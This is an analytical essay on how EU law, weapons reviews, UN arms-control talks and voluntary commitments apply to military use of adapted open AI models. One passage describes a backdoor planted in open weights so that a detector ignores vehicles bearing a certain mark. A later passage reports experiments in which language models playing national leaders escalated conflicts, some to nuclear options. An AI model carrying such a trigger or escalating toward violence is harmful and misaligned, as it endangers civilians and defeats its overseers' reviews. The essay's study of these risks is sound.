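The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations.

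Many of the models that armies have adapted are too small for any of these duties to apply. Training the small YOLO detector took about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/67,000 of the 10^23 threshold. Even the first Llama 13B, the model behind ChatBIT, would have fallen just short, at roughly 8 × 10^22.

Fine-tuning rarely creates new duties either. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's responsibilities for it only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model like Llama 13B, that threshold is 2.7 × 10^22 operations. Fine-tuning it three times over on 100,000 records of 500 tokens each takes about 6 × 13 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/2,000 of the threshold.

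### One European model, from release to police use

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a model that answers questions about images, using 3 × 10^24 operations, and publishes the weights under an open licence. The AI Act requires the company to publish a summary of the model's training content and follow its copyright policy, but not to prevent military use.

A defence contractor in Munich might download an openly available model and fine-tune it on drone footage to report the type and position of armoured vehicles. If the contractor intends to sell the system only to armed forces, the AI Act does not apply to it. German export law probably does, because software specially designed for military use generally needs a licence before it leaves the country, even if the buyer is in another EU state.

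The Belgian army then buys the system. EU procurement law governs how the army chooses its supplier but sets no safety standards for the model. Belgian officials must decide whether the system forms part of a weapon and therefore needs a legal review, and nobody outside the government has to approve its use. The law of war governs any attack that relies on the system's reports.

In 2029 the army lends the system to a local police force for a weekend. The AI Act applies to police use, however brief, and recital 24 makes the police responsible for complying. What they must do depends on the task:

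- If they search drone images for a lost hiker in an orange jacket, the system probably doesn't belong to any of the Act's high-risk categories.
- If they use it to search recorded footage of a football crowd for a suspect's face, the system is high-risk. The police then need documented testing, human oversight and authorisation from a judge or a similar authority.
- If they search live footage of the crowd for faces, they are breaking the law unless a narrow exception applies, such as an imminent terrorist threat.

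The high-risk duties should apply by 2029, since the Commission's November 2025 proposal would delay them until December 2027 at the latest. But the police might not be able to fulfil them, because they would need to know what footage the contractor trained the system on, and the army may have classified that information. An army that expects to lend equipment to civilian agencies would therefore benefit from asking for documentation that meets civilian standards when it buys the system.

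### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, and its signatories include the United States, Canada and Japan as well as European countries.

The convention excludes matters of national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. Human rights law already binds these governments, so the condition mainly restates an existing duty. A citizen who thinks that an intelligence service has misused AI would do better to rely on the older European Convention on Human Rights, because it has a court.

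### Weapons reviews under Article 36

The AI Act defers to the law of war, which requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties concern particular attacks. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies much earlier. It obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances".

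More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and China. The United States has not, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974. Researchers usually put the number of states known to hold regular reviews at only about twenty. Others may hold them in secret, since Article 36 does not require states to publish the results or involve outsiders.

Lawyers disagree about whether programs that recommend targets need such a review. These programs apply no force themselves, but an army that plans its attacks around one has arguably adopted a new method of warfare.

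An event note on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, places legal reviews at the procurement stage. Software downloaded for free may escape review because nobody buys it, so an army needs some other way to prompt one, such as a rule that lawyers must see any software before a unit connects it to a weapon.

### What a review would ask of an adapted open model

Suppose an army fine-tunes an open detector to find armoured vehicles and installs it on a drone that attacks whatever it finds. The reviewers would need to know how often the detector makes mistakes where the army plans to use it. On a mostly civilian road, a detector that caught 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flagged 2% of the civilian ones could flag more civilian vehicles than military ones. On a front line where 900 of 1,000 vehicles were military, the same detector would flag 810 military vehicles and two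 civilian ones. The reviewers might approve the drone for the front line and forbid it on the road.

Open weights make some of this work easier, because reviewers can test the model as often as they like on their own secret images and keep an exact copy of the version they approved. But they may not know what the original developer trained it on, or whether someone tampered with the weights before the army downloaded them. For example, an attacker could have trained the model to ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal.

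Quick retraining, one reason Ukrainian companies prefer small models, is harder to deal with. If engineers retrain a detector every two weeks and a review takes three months, the version under review will be about six versions out of date by the time the review ends. Each new version may also be worse at something the old one did well. For example, fine-tuning on tanks under netting can change how the model classifies buses.

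Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a report from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, call for continuous legal review of materially modified systems. One practical way to do this would be for lawyers to approve a procedure instead of a single version. They could agree on error rates and a fixed set of test images with many ambulances, buses and civilian trucks, then let engineers install any new version that stays within those rates. A new type of target would require another full review. Engineers would have to keep the test images out of the training data, or the results would be meaningless.

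### The consensus rule and the draft text

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts known as the GGE on LAWS ("lethal autonomous weapons systems").

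In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether that instrument would be a treaty (UNODA, 2025). The group then met for ten days a year. The members' own annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and would be able to deactivate the weapon in time. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, including by learning during the operation, without human intervention.

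Much of the draft restated existing law, and the practical measures were worded only as things states "should" do. These measures were still the draft's most useful part because they would have given officers something definite to check. An order that lets a group of drones attack armoured vehicles within a five-kilometre square, for two hours and no more than ten times, is much easier to assess than a general instruction to keep the weapon under control.

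The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, held the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. France listed several points that needed more work, including reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and testing. The United States agreed that the group had not settled when and how states should review modifications. This omission is serious for open models because armies modify them constantly.

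Human control was easier to agree on, partly because governments interpret it differently. Russia told the meeting that each state should decide the forms and methods of control for itself. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that control did not have to be constant or direct at every phase. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, also accepted weapons reviews only as far as its own obligations require. It rejected any duty to share source code or training data.

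### Which systems the talks cover

The final report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without an operator's intervention. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that whether a system qualifies depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group that the attackers have chosen themselves. The description therefore covers a drone that searches a valley for any tank, but apparently not one that homes in on a tank its pilot has selected, as most of Ukraine's drones do.

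Decision-support systems largely fall outside the talks because a person approves each attack. An army could therefore keep a system outside any future rules by adding a button that an officer must press before each strike, even if the officer never checks the target.

The new description may cover more than its drafters intended. Earlier versions required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the final one requires only that they operate together. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, that modern armies connect many sensors and analysis programs to many weapons. Any of these programs might supply the data for an autonomous attack, so it might count as part of the weapon and require a review under Article 36. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old.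 If Sari's reading prevailed, the rules would cover some targeting software, but only where it was connected to an autonomous weapon.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The final report went to a review conference in Geneva, which the treaty's members hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

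The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that Israel did too. On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise in which the expert group will write an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

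Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. One diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems about right, since the group now has to draft an instrument, but the governments that blocked a treaty this year can do so again in 2028.

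The United States and Russia have both argued that existing law is sufficient, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes. The United States prefers voluntary rules and has proposed that states share how they apply the law. Russia goes further and sees no convincing reason for any additional restrictions. It also says autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians.

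China's position is less clear. In September it supported further rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It has backed a ban in principle since 2018, but in a 2022 paper it defined the weapons it considers unacceptable so narrowly that few armies would want one. To meet the definition, a weapon would have to be, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to expand its own abilities beyond what people expected.

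Existing law covers these weapons, and no government in the talks disputes that. But the law's general terms leave important questions open, such as how long a drone may search for targets before its commander can no longer foresee the effects. A treaty could limit the search time or at least require commanders to set a limit. The best argument against a fixed limit is that it might forbid a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the artillery it replaced. This argument supports flexible limits but does not justify making them voluntary.

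Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but it would bind only the states that joined. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the discussion between forums. Five European states near Russia, including Poland and Finland, have recently left the landmine treaty because they want mines for their own defence. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to leave as soon as they felt threatened by a country outside it.

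### Voluntary commitments

Governments have also made several non-binding commitments. The United States led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and the Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits.

| Commitment | Support | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Responsible use and further discussion |
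| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Nearly 60 states, including the US but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, and the ability to switch off a misbehaving system |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states, including the US but not China | Human involvement in the use of force, with specific wording on nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against | International law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle |
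| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the US or China | Human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing |

The Political Declaration has the most practical content. It covers military AI in general, so an army that follows it would test its decision-support systems as well as its weapons. But governments do not have to prove that they follow it, and the states with the most to gain from ignoring it have not endorsed it. The REAIM summits have lost support as their texts have become more specific, although the change of American administration also contributed.

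The General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions, but they are not binding. In 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. Vestner and Cleobury (2026) explain in *AI in the Military Domain* that the Assembly's discussions on military AI now have a separate forum. That forum is currently the most inclusive place to discuss decision-support systems, because nearly every country takes part and the subject is not limited to weapons.

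### Rules on use and the origin of a model

The law of war applies equally to an attack planned with Llama, DeepSeek or an army's own software. It regulates what people do in a conflict, so a commander cannot avoid it by downloading a model from abroad or removing the model's safeguards. Armed groups must also obey its basic rules, even though they have no procurement office or weapons lawyers.

Rules on use also avoid the hardest technical questions in export control, such as how much retraining turns a crop-monitoring model into a weapon. A court can instead ask whether the attackers had good reason to believe that the vehicle they hit was a military target, how they checked, and what they knew about the software's mistakes.

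The disadvantage is that a court considers those questions only after an attack and depends on the army's own records. Requiring armies to keep the model version, the sensor data and the name of the person who authorised the attack would help investigators wherever the model came from. The December draft required states to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents, but gave no outsider a right to see the evidence.

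### Why software is hard to verify

An agreement between rivals also needs some way to detect cheating before a war. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, compare AI with nuclear weapons in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside. The missiles carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors used a detector to measure the neutrons coming from them. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI has no comparable physical signature.

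Two drones may have the same camera, processor and explosive, even if only one waits for a pilot to confirm the target. An inspector with access to the software could calculate its hash, a short digital fingerprint, and check that it matches that of an approved version. Suppose a country has secretly installed forbidden software on 1% of its 10,000 drones. If inspectors check 50 at random, they have about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of missing every forbidden one. They would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The country could also install the forbidden software on all 10,000 after the inspectors left.

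Inspectors given access to a large model's weights could not yet reliably predict its behaviour by examining them. Access would also be risky for the country under inspection, because an enemy that obtained a target detector could test camouflage against it until some worked.

Fujimoto and Benz see a closer parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Biological research involves many companies and small laboratories, and most of its equipment has civilian uses. Limits on AI would be hard to verify for the same reasons, and software is even easier to copy and hide than a microbe.

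### What AI researchers could contribute

Despite these obstacles, Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control, as physicists did during the Cold War. They propose research on what countries could safely show inspectors, such as weights, code, training data or logs, and on how to prove that a system lacks a forbidden ability. They also suggest monitoring the computing power that countries use for military AI, using tamper-resistant hardware. Limiting the monitoring to military systems would avoid burdening civilian developers.

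The monitoring proposal depends on a hypothesis, which its proponents say needs testing, that computing power is more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally. The available evidence on drones is against this, since training a small detector takes too little computing for any monitoring system to pick up. The hypothesis is more plausible for large models that help with strategy or cyberattacks. But an army can download a model trained by a civilian laboratory, so a system that counted only military computing would miss most of the computing used to produce it.

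Fujimoto and Benz also worry that AI could itself undermine an agreement. They cite experiments in which researchers told language models to act as the leaders of rival countries. All five models in one experiment escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if armies used such models today. This goes too far, because the experiments gave the models authority that governments can keep for themselves. An agreement could directly forbid giving models that authority, and the results are a good reason to do so.

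Their more modest suggestions seem more achievable. They accept that it may be too early for formal limits and point to confidence-building measures, in which rivals reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation without reducing their weapons. The United States and China could use their planned incident channel to explain why a drone has strayed across a border. The message would give the other side a reason to wait before responding, even though it would not prove that the drone had malfunctioned.
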